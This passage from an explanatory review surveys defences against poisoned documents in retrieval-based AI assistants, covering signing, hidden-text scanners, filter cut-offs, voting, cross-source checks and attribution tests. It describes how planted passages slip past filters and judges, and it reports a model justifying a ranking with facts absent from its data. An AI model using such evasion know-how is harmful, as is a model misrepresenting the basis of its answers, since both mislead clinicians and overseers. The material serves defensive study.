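TRACE can also raise false alarms when several honest passages agree. On 17 questions for which several genuine passages supported the right answer, its false alarm rate rose to 39%. As with the monitors of medical answers, most alerts would be wrong if attacks were rare. If 1% of answers involved planted text, only about 6% of alerts at the balanced setting would be right. Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE as a first screen for this reason.

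The test attack also suited TRACE because it planted five passages for every question, all supporting the same answer. TRACE isn't designed to catch a single planted passage, which was often enough for an attack to succeed in the medical and financial experiments. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it can't be used with assistants whose provider offers only the finished text.

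Other tools, such as RAGForensics, are used after a user reports a wrong answer. RAGForensics has a language model examine the passages retrieved for that answer. When Chen and colleagues reran it, it caught 85% to 99% of the poisoned sets but took 5 to 17 seconds per question. It also depends on someone noticing the error first.

An organisation that logged the context could more simply repeat the question with each passage removed in turn, which takes five extra runs for five passages. If three of the passages were copies, removing one might change nothing, so staff should also remove all passages with a common origin together. This test identifies the passage or passages that changed the answer, but someone still has to decide whether they were forged, outdated or correct.

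### Standards, guidance and adoption

*VectorSmuggle* (2026) describes existing signing systems for other kinds of content. Sigstore attaches signatures to published software and records the signers' certificates in a public log. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) covers images, video and audio with a chain of signed records that can show the capture device and later edits. SchemaPin, by the team behind *VectorSmuggle*, signs the descriptions of tools that AI agents use.

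None of these tracks a sentence from a guideline through chunks and summaries into an answer. *VectorSmuggle* reports that search vectors, the lists of numbers stored in an index, had no provenance system, and proposes signing each vector together with its source text and the model that produced the vector. Signing exposes later tampering, but it would not stop the dishonest publisher in the Feretzakis and Papaspyridis experiments, because that publisher does the signing.

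Official guidance recommends much the same tools. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *AI Data Security*. Its voluntary advice is that organisations should track the origin of data they use to train and run AI systems, check its integrity with hashes, and authenticate changes with digital signatures. OWASP recommends regular integrity checks on the document collection but, as Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out, does not explain how to link the vectors to their text. Brazil's June 2026 guidance for courts is more specific about what to record, but it concerns suspicious text that staff have already found.

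Adoption of provenance checks looks low, at least among systems that work with text. Most of the attack papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues tampered with the document collection, but only 4 of its 56 defence papers worked mainly on protecting or tracing that collection. Two of the four trace bad answers back to passages. The other two spread control of the collection across several parties, or attach cryptographic evidence to each step from source to answer. Research papers are only indirect evidence of what hospitals, law firms and banks do, and some of these institutions may keep good records without publishing anything about them.

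### Insiders, signed errors and small publishers

An employee with a valid key can sign a false document, and every check will pass. In earlier work by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, a poisoned but correctly signed package passed all their tests. Their later design helps by dividing authority. One key can add new text, but changing existing text needs signatures from several editors, and a log exposes attempts to rewrite the history or return to an old version. One insider could still add a false passage, but the signature would show whose key it was, so the organisation could withdraw everything else signed with that key.

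Correcting honest mistakes requires a fast way to withdraw documents, because the signature on a misprinted dose stays valid after the misprint is discovered. The hospital's software has to check regularly whether the society has withdrawn anything, then use its log to find the copies. If it checks monthly, the wrong dose could remain in use for a month after the correction.

Approved lists also favour large institutions. A national regulator can afford to manage signing keys, but a patients' group, a rural clinic or a court in a poor country may not. An assistant that reads only signed text from major publishers will miss a small clinic's early warning about a side effect. It will also repeat any view those publishers share, so the list itself can introduce bias. Established bodies could sign on behalf of small ones, but they would then have a say in which small bodies' text the assistant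 reads.

A list is the wrong tool for some work. A lawyer's case file consists largely of unsigned emails and documents from the other side, and a doctor has to consider what patients say, which is also unsigned. Excluding that material would make the assistant useless, so in these cases the record should describe the source and leave the judgement to the reader.

Readers may ignore a description of a source, as people choosing a fund did when they learned that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a stake in their choice. A general badge such as "verified" will probably do little better, and it encourages people to assume that someone has checked the facts. A specific note, such as "supplied by the defendant on 3 May, unsigned", gives a lawyer a reason to read the document differently. For a rule such as a maximum dose, the hospital shouldn't depend on anyone reading a note. Its software can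 refuse to answer from an unsigned or outdated document.

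## Tests of filters, cross-checking and repeated runs

An assistant that has to read unsigned material needs other defences. Software can inspect the text, compare it with other documents, or measure how much an answer depends on it. All of these methods also make mistakes on legitimate material, and removing a correct guideline can harm a patient too.

### Removing concealed text

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) is a tool that looks for text that the model receives but the reader can't see. It searches the extracted text for wording that resembles an instruction to an AI. It then makes an image of the part of the page where that wording should be, runs character recognition on the image, and lists any words that are in the extracted text but not in the image. The method doesn't depend on how the text was hidden, and the tool flagged all 26 test documents that Murray built. On 3,402 documents,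 including research papers, CVs and theses, the false alarm rate was about 0.092%, or roughly one in 1,100.

Such a check raises few enough false alarms to run on every incoming file, but it only examines wording that resembles an instruction. It would miss most of the tampered résumés in the study that Mintz cites, because they hid invented skills and jobs instead of instructions. Checking all the text would probably raise many more false alarms, since honest files can contain invisible text for search and accessibility.

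A filter also has to check both a page's embedded text and its image. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) warns that checking only one can miss content that appears only in the other. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found that all seven commercial AI services they tested could receive text that differed from the visible page, and that the safety filters they tried covered only some cases. They offer their own scanner as a way to pick out files for closer inspection.

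### Why a good ranking can still let planted text through

Filters for visible text usually give each retrieved passage a suspicion score and drop those above a cut-off. Researchers often report how well the scores rank passages using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen planted passage scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. But a hospital has to choose one cut-off in advance and apply it to every passage, and AUROC doesn't measure how well the filter works at that cut-off.

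Suppose a filter blocks passages that score above 0.5. In testing, planted passages score about 0.9 and clean ones about 0.01. A different kind of planted passage then scores 0.3. Every planted passage still ranks above every clean one, so the AUROC is still 1, but the filter blocks none of the new planted passages. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 would work here, but clean scores are more spread out with real filters, so a lower cut-off also blocks clean passages.

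Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found this failure in an October study of ten defences, three of which were versions of a scorer they had built. On a medical collection, their scorer at first caught every planted passage and blocked no clean ones. But the planted passages were much shorter than the clean ones. When Kumar and Sahaym evened out the lengths without changing the false claims, the AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.953, yet the scorer missed 98.6% of the planted passages at its normal cut-off. A cut-off that blocked 5% of clean passages would have reduced the misses to 32.1%. In a similar test, setting the cut-off from clean passages alone reduced the misses only from 98.3% to 75.0%.

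Length was one of two clues that had made filters look better than they were in earlier tests. The other comes from *PoisonedRAG*, the 2024 attack that many defence papers reuse. Its released code puts the target question, word for word, into every planted passage, so a filter can catch these passages by spotting the question, without examining the claim. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the original passages, the search still retrieved 93% of them. RAGuard, the filter from the 2025 test with five planted texts per question, then missed 76.3% of the planted passages, up from 19.1%. Its AUROC also fell from 0.953 to 0.758, so moving the cut-off would not have restored the earlier result.

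These clues are common. Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 published evaluations. At least 8 used passages containing the question, and another 5 had a length or repetition clue instead. In one of them, word count alone separated planted from clean passages almost perfectly. Twelve evaluations did not report how many clean passages the filter blocked at the cut-off it would use in practice.

The next table gives that missing figure for several filters, tested on planted passages with the clues still in them. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of planted passages the filter missed, and the second is the percentage of clean passages it blocked.

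| Filter and what it looks for | Medical | Financial | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (improbable wording) | 6.2 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.5 | 55.1 / 0.0 |
| RAGuard (wording, and similarity to the question) | 0.0 / 11.5 | 14.6 / 10.4 | 7.8 / 10.8 |
| TrustRAG, first stage (groups of similar passages) | 0.0 / 1.4 | 0.9 / 66.5 | 0.4 / 14.7 |
| RAGDefender (groups of similar passages) | 0.0 / 5.5 | 8.1 / 11.9 | 33.9 / 2.9 |
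| Contradictions between passages | 100 / 18.5 | 96.1 / 53.2 | 79.3 / 50.7 |
| Simple check for the question itself | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 29.8 | 7.7 / 2.9 |

Kumar and Sahaym included the simple check only to show how much the clue could catch on its own. On legal contracts, the check caught as many planted passages as RAGuard and blocked far fewer clean ones. The contradiction check did worst, probably because it keeps the largest group of passages that agree, and the planted passages agreed with one another.

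If an assistant normally keeps five legal passages per question and the filter's mistakes are independent, blocking 10.8% of clean passages would remove at least one for about 44% of questions. In a contract, the missing passage could contain an exception that changes the answer. TrustRAG's released code removed every passage for 84 of 100 general-knowledge questions, mostly because planted text had filled all five places, leaving the model with no documents.

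The right cut-off depends on which mistake does more harm. If the score is a true probability that a passage is planted, and missing a planted passage is ρ times as harmful as blocking a clean one, the filter should block when the score is at least

1 / (1 + ρ)

The right cut-off for a filter depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. It is 50% when the two are equally bad and about 5% when a miss is 20 times worse. Setting the cut-off this way instead of fixing it at 50% changed no decisions in 12 of 26 combinations of collection and attack. In 5 of those, the two cut-offs were the same, and in the other 7, no score fell between them. On the medical passages with the clues left in, no score fell anywhere in the range where the choice of cut-off matters, so a hospital can't use a benchmark like that to check whether it has chosen a good one.

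The study is small, with 40 test questions per collection and one search method. The researchers generated most of the planted passages from published templates and mostly used their own versions of other people's filters. They do not offer their scorer as a solution, because an attacker who tuned passages against it got 97.7% of them past it.

### Relevance filters and defences inside the search

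A filter that keeps only the most relevant documents can increase the share of planted text. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested small open models that forecast events from a collection of 17.4 million news articles, with five false articles added for each question. A forecaster with a strict relevance filter kept 5 articles, of which 3.7 were false, while one with a looser filter kept 10, of which 4.1 were false. The model behind both forecasters had also written each false article for the exact question, so these articles rated as more relevant than ordinary news.

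Lu and Zhang also tried rejecting text that was too predictable, often a sign of AI writing. When it was set to reject 5% of genuine articles, this filter removed all the false ones, but it caught only 31% after a minor change in how the model wrote them. Publishers increasingly use AI to write honest articles as well, so the filter could reject more of those too.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) tests two changes to the search step. RAGPart splits each document into fragments and averages their embeddings, the numbers used to match documents to questions, which weakens the effect of a few words inserted to make the document rank higher. RAGMask hides one part of a document at a time and looks for a part whose removal sharply weakens the match to the question. On general and financial questions, both methods retrieved fewer planted documents but were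 slightly worse at finding relevant ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither can catch a fluent false statement about the exact topic, because the search measures how closely a document resembles the question and doesn't check whether it is true.

### Answering from each passage separately

A majority method has the model answer from each passage separately, then picks the most common answer. Suppose a nurse asks for a drug's maximum dose, and the search returns three genuine passages that give 5 mg and two planted ones that give 50 mg. The model answers 5 mg three times and 50 mg twice, so the method picks 5 mg. If a third planted passage replaced a genuine one, the method would pick 50 mg.

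This assumes that every genuine passage contains enough information to answer the question on its own. Some will discuss the drug without giving the dose, and the model should then decline to answer. The table shows how often the right answer gets more votes than the planted one. In the last column, each genuine passage independently has a 60% chance of producing a vote for the right dose and otherwise produces no vote.

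| Planted passages among five | Every genuine passage gives the dose | Genuine passages give it 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99% |
| 1 | 100% | 82% |
| 2 | 100% | 22% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |

With two planted passages among the five, the right answer wins only if all three genuine passages contain it. The probability of that is 0.6³, or about 22%. Another 43% of cases end in a tie, which the system could send to a person. The method can therefore fail before planted passages form a majority. Two is a realistic number, since the earlier estimate for a narrow topic was 2.5.

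Lu and Zhang had a forecaster make one forecast per article and one with no article, then take the median. With no false articles, this improved its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, from 0.250 to 0.222. One false article per question moved 18% of eligible forecasts across the 50% line, compared with 56% without the defence. Five false articles moved 52%, compared with 74% without it. The defence was weaker against five because the median was taken over about seven forecasts, most of them based on false articles.

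Pathmanathan and colleagues object that this method needs several passages that are each enough to answer the question, plus a separate model run for each one. Medical questions often don't meet the first condition. A safe dose may depend on both a kidney result in the patient's chart and a table in the guideline, and a model that reads only one of them can't work out the dose.

### Comparing separate collections

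Organisations could also check one another's documents. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems*, propose a framework called SecureCollaRAG for sources such as hospitals that each keep their own files. It has four steps:

1. Each source searches its own files and sends its five best documents to a central server.
2. The server links documents that resemble each other. A trained network scores each document's credibility from these links, its content and its source's record.
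3. A language model checks borderline documents for claims that defy common sense.
4. The server drops documents with low scores and updates each source's reliability rating.

The table shows results with DeepSeek-V3, a large open model. Attack success here means the share of all answers that another model judged wrong against a reference, so it includes mistakes the attack did not cause. The subtle attack changes a few details in otherwise normal text.

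| Set-up | Medical, *PoisonedRAG* | Medical, subtle attack | Financial, *PoisonedRAG* | Financial, subtle attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hostile source, no defence | 97.0% | 78.7% | 99.2% | 84.4% |
| Several sources, no defence | 78.8% | 32.1% | 93.1% | 49.6% |
| RobustRAG (separate answers) | 80.1% | 38.4% | 81.5% | 40.0% |
| FilterRAG (keyword density) | 8.5% | 18.2% | 8.2% | 24.2% |
| SecureCollaRAG | 5.2% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 6.1% |

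In the medical test, SecureCollaRAG wrongly rejected fewer than 7% of the genuine documents. The results were weaker with a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B. Attack success rates ranged from 9% to 26% on the same four tests, and FilterRAG did better on one of them. RobustRAG's poor results may not be a fair test of voting, because the researchers apparently applied the voting within each source, where a hostile source's documents can all agree. The network had also trained on documents altered by the same method as the subtle attack, which probably helped.

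The framework assumes that fewer than half of the sources are hostile and that they act independently. Either assumption can fail for a particular question. Suppose three of ten hospitals are hostile, but only two of the seven honest ones have any documents on a rare disease. The hostile hospitals then outnumber the honest ones by three to two on that subject. If one company supplies the same false leaflet to all three, they are not independent either. Comparing sources can also count against a hospital that is right, for example when it has adopted a new guideline and the six other honest hospitals still use the old one.

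### Choosing when to trust the documents

An assistant could instead decide, for each question, whether to use the documents. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* tested this with Med-TrustRouter, in which one model answers each question in several ways and a second model evaluates the supplied material. The test used three clean question sets and four with misleading material, either a false passage or a faulty chain of reasoning. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

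| Method | Exam questions, clean | Research questions, clean | Exam questions, false passage | Harder questions, faulty reasoning | Worst of all seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own knowledge | 85.7 | 48.1 | 86.4 | 68.0 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 87.1 | 69.7 | 54.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| InstructRAG | 92.0 | 72.2 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| Astute RAG | 89.3 | 54.8 | 91.1 | 65.0 | 54.8 |
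| Med-TrustRouter | 88.8 | 70.5 | 88.1 | 71.1 | 69.2 |

No fixed strategy was safe across all the test sets. Ignoring the documents protected the model from false passages but left it at 48.1% on research questions, where it needed them. InstructRAG and Astute RAG, two published methods for handling unreliable evidence, each did very well on some sets and badly on others. RobustRAG scored lower on all four misleading sets than the model did using only its own knowledge, but each question came with only one passage or chain of reasoning, so there were no other documents to outvote it.

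Med-TrustRouter produces five candidate answers. One comes from the model's own knowledge, one uses the retrieved passage, and one reviews the supplied reasoning. In the other two, the second model checks the direct answer, and the first model reconciles its own knowledge with the supplied material. A set of 30 small statistical models then estimates how likely each candidate is to be right, based on signals such as agreement between the answers. The score for each candidate is

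score = estimated gain over the direct answer − 0.25 × spread of the estimates

Suppose the direct answer has an estimated 70% chance of being right and the passage-based answer 78%, with a spread of 12 points. The score is 8 − 3, or 5 points. The system switches to the passage-based answer only if this score beats the direct answer's by at least 2 points and the estimates don't vary too much.

If the second model, the judge, marks the passage as trustworthy, however, the system skips that safety test and picks an answer that uses the supplied material. This helps on research questions, but it also lets a planted passage bypass the main safeguard if the judge wrongly approves it. In development, the judge detected about 92% to 93% of the poisoned passages. On the misleading sets, the system still overturned 4.0% to 12.9% of correct direct answers.

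The system's average accuracy across the seven sets was 78.9%, against 78.0% for InstructRAG, a difference that could be due to chance. Its advantage was in worst-case accuracy. Simple voting over the same five candidate answers reached only 59.8% on its worst set, so the method of choosing between answers mattered more than having several. The system makes about 5.8 model calls per question and must first be trained on questions with known answers. The main test used only multiple-choice questions, unlike most questions asked in a hospital.

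### Measuring one document's influence

A paired run with one passage removed measures what that passage did. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual score for passage i:

sᵢ = log P(answer | all passages) − log P(answer | all passages except i)

If the model gives an answer with a probability of 80% with all five passages and 20% without the third, that passage scores ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. A score of zero means removing the passage made no difference. The same paper describes a rule that adds up the positive scores and credits any passage whose score is at least an equal share of the total, which is 20% for five passages. If no score is positive, the rule attributes the answer to the model's own knowledge. That could mislead an investigation when the planted passages are copies of each other, because removing one changes nothing and the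 rule would attribute the forger's answer to the model's own knowledge.

Many providers don't reveal these probabilities, so an organisation may have to count answers over repeated runs. In Lu and Zhang's test, 12% of clean forecasts crossed the 50% line on a second run with nothing changed, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence. Ten runs with all five passages and ten with each one removed would take 60 runs for one question. That is reasonable for investigating a dangerous answer but not for checking every answer. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the influence of every part of a prompt with a number of runs that depends on the required accuracy, not the prompt's length. Their method relies on an assumption about how stably the model responds, and they tried it only on a small retrieval task.

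As in the medical tests, the comparison should also include harmless text. When Lu and Zhang replaced the false articles with five balanced ones on the same topic, 30% of one model's eligible forecasts rose above 50%.

Removing a passage also fails to show whether the model used it when the model already knows the answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, instead replaced a fact, such as a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked again. The model had relied on the passages if its new answer contained the false date, and had answered from memory if it kept the original. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those claims still had a citation, so a citation is weak evidence that the cited document produced the answer.

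Scores based on removing passages distinguished the two cases poorly, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67. Checking whether a cited passage supported the claim did no better than chance. The replacement test also has a weakness, because models fell back on memory more often when the new date was less plausible. All six models were small and dated, and the largest reported the changed date but objected to the source in about a quarter of its answers.

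Measuring how much a passage changes the answer is most useful for deciding what to inspect first, such as an unsigned passage that alone changed a drug dose. A large change doesn't prove contamination, because a correct new guideline should also change the answer a great deal.

### Hiding names to expose what a model already believed

What a model learned in training can also distort its analysis of sound data. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, April 2026) tested for this by running each analysis twice, once with real names and once with codes such as "Gene_088". For four cancers, the study gave Claude measurements for 100 genes and asked it to rank the 20 best drug targets using only that data. On average, 16% of the top 20 changed when the names were hidden. Both versions found the same number of targets that already had approved drugs.

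Claude ranked the well-known cancer gene KRAS first for one type of bowel cancer when it could see the gene's name, and justified this by citing existing drugs that the data didn't mention. When a code replaced the name, Claude ranked it fifth. In a similar test on S&P 500 companies, an average of 7 of the 20 recommended shares changed.

Some of these changes may be random. The cancer rankings come from single runs, and Cuccarese doesn't report how much two runs with hidden names would differ. In the share test, two companies moved up in four of five runs when their names were visible, which is better evidence that the names had a consistent effect. Hiding names doesn't necessarily make an analysis more accurate, because what a model remembers about a gene or company may be true and useful.

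Cuccarese's test looked at influence from training while the supplied data stayed the same, whereas a test for tainted context changes the supplied text and keeps the model's knowledge the same. Suppose somebody plants a false report that a company has recalled its main product. Replacing the company's name with a code would stop the model from using what it remembers about the company, but the false report would still lower the company's ranking. Asking again without the report would show by how much.
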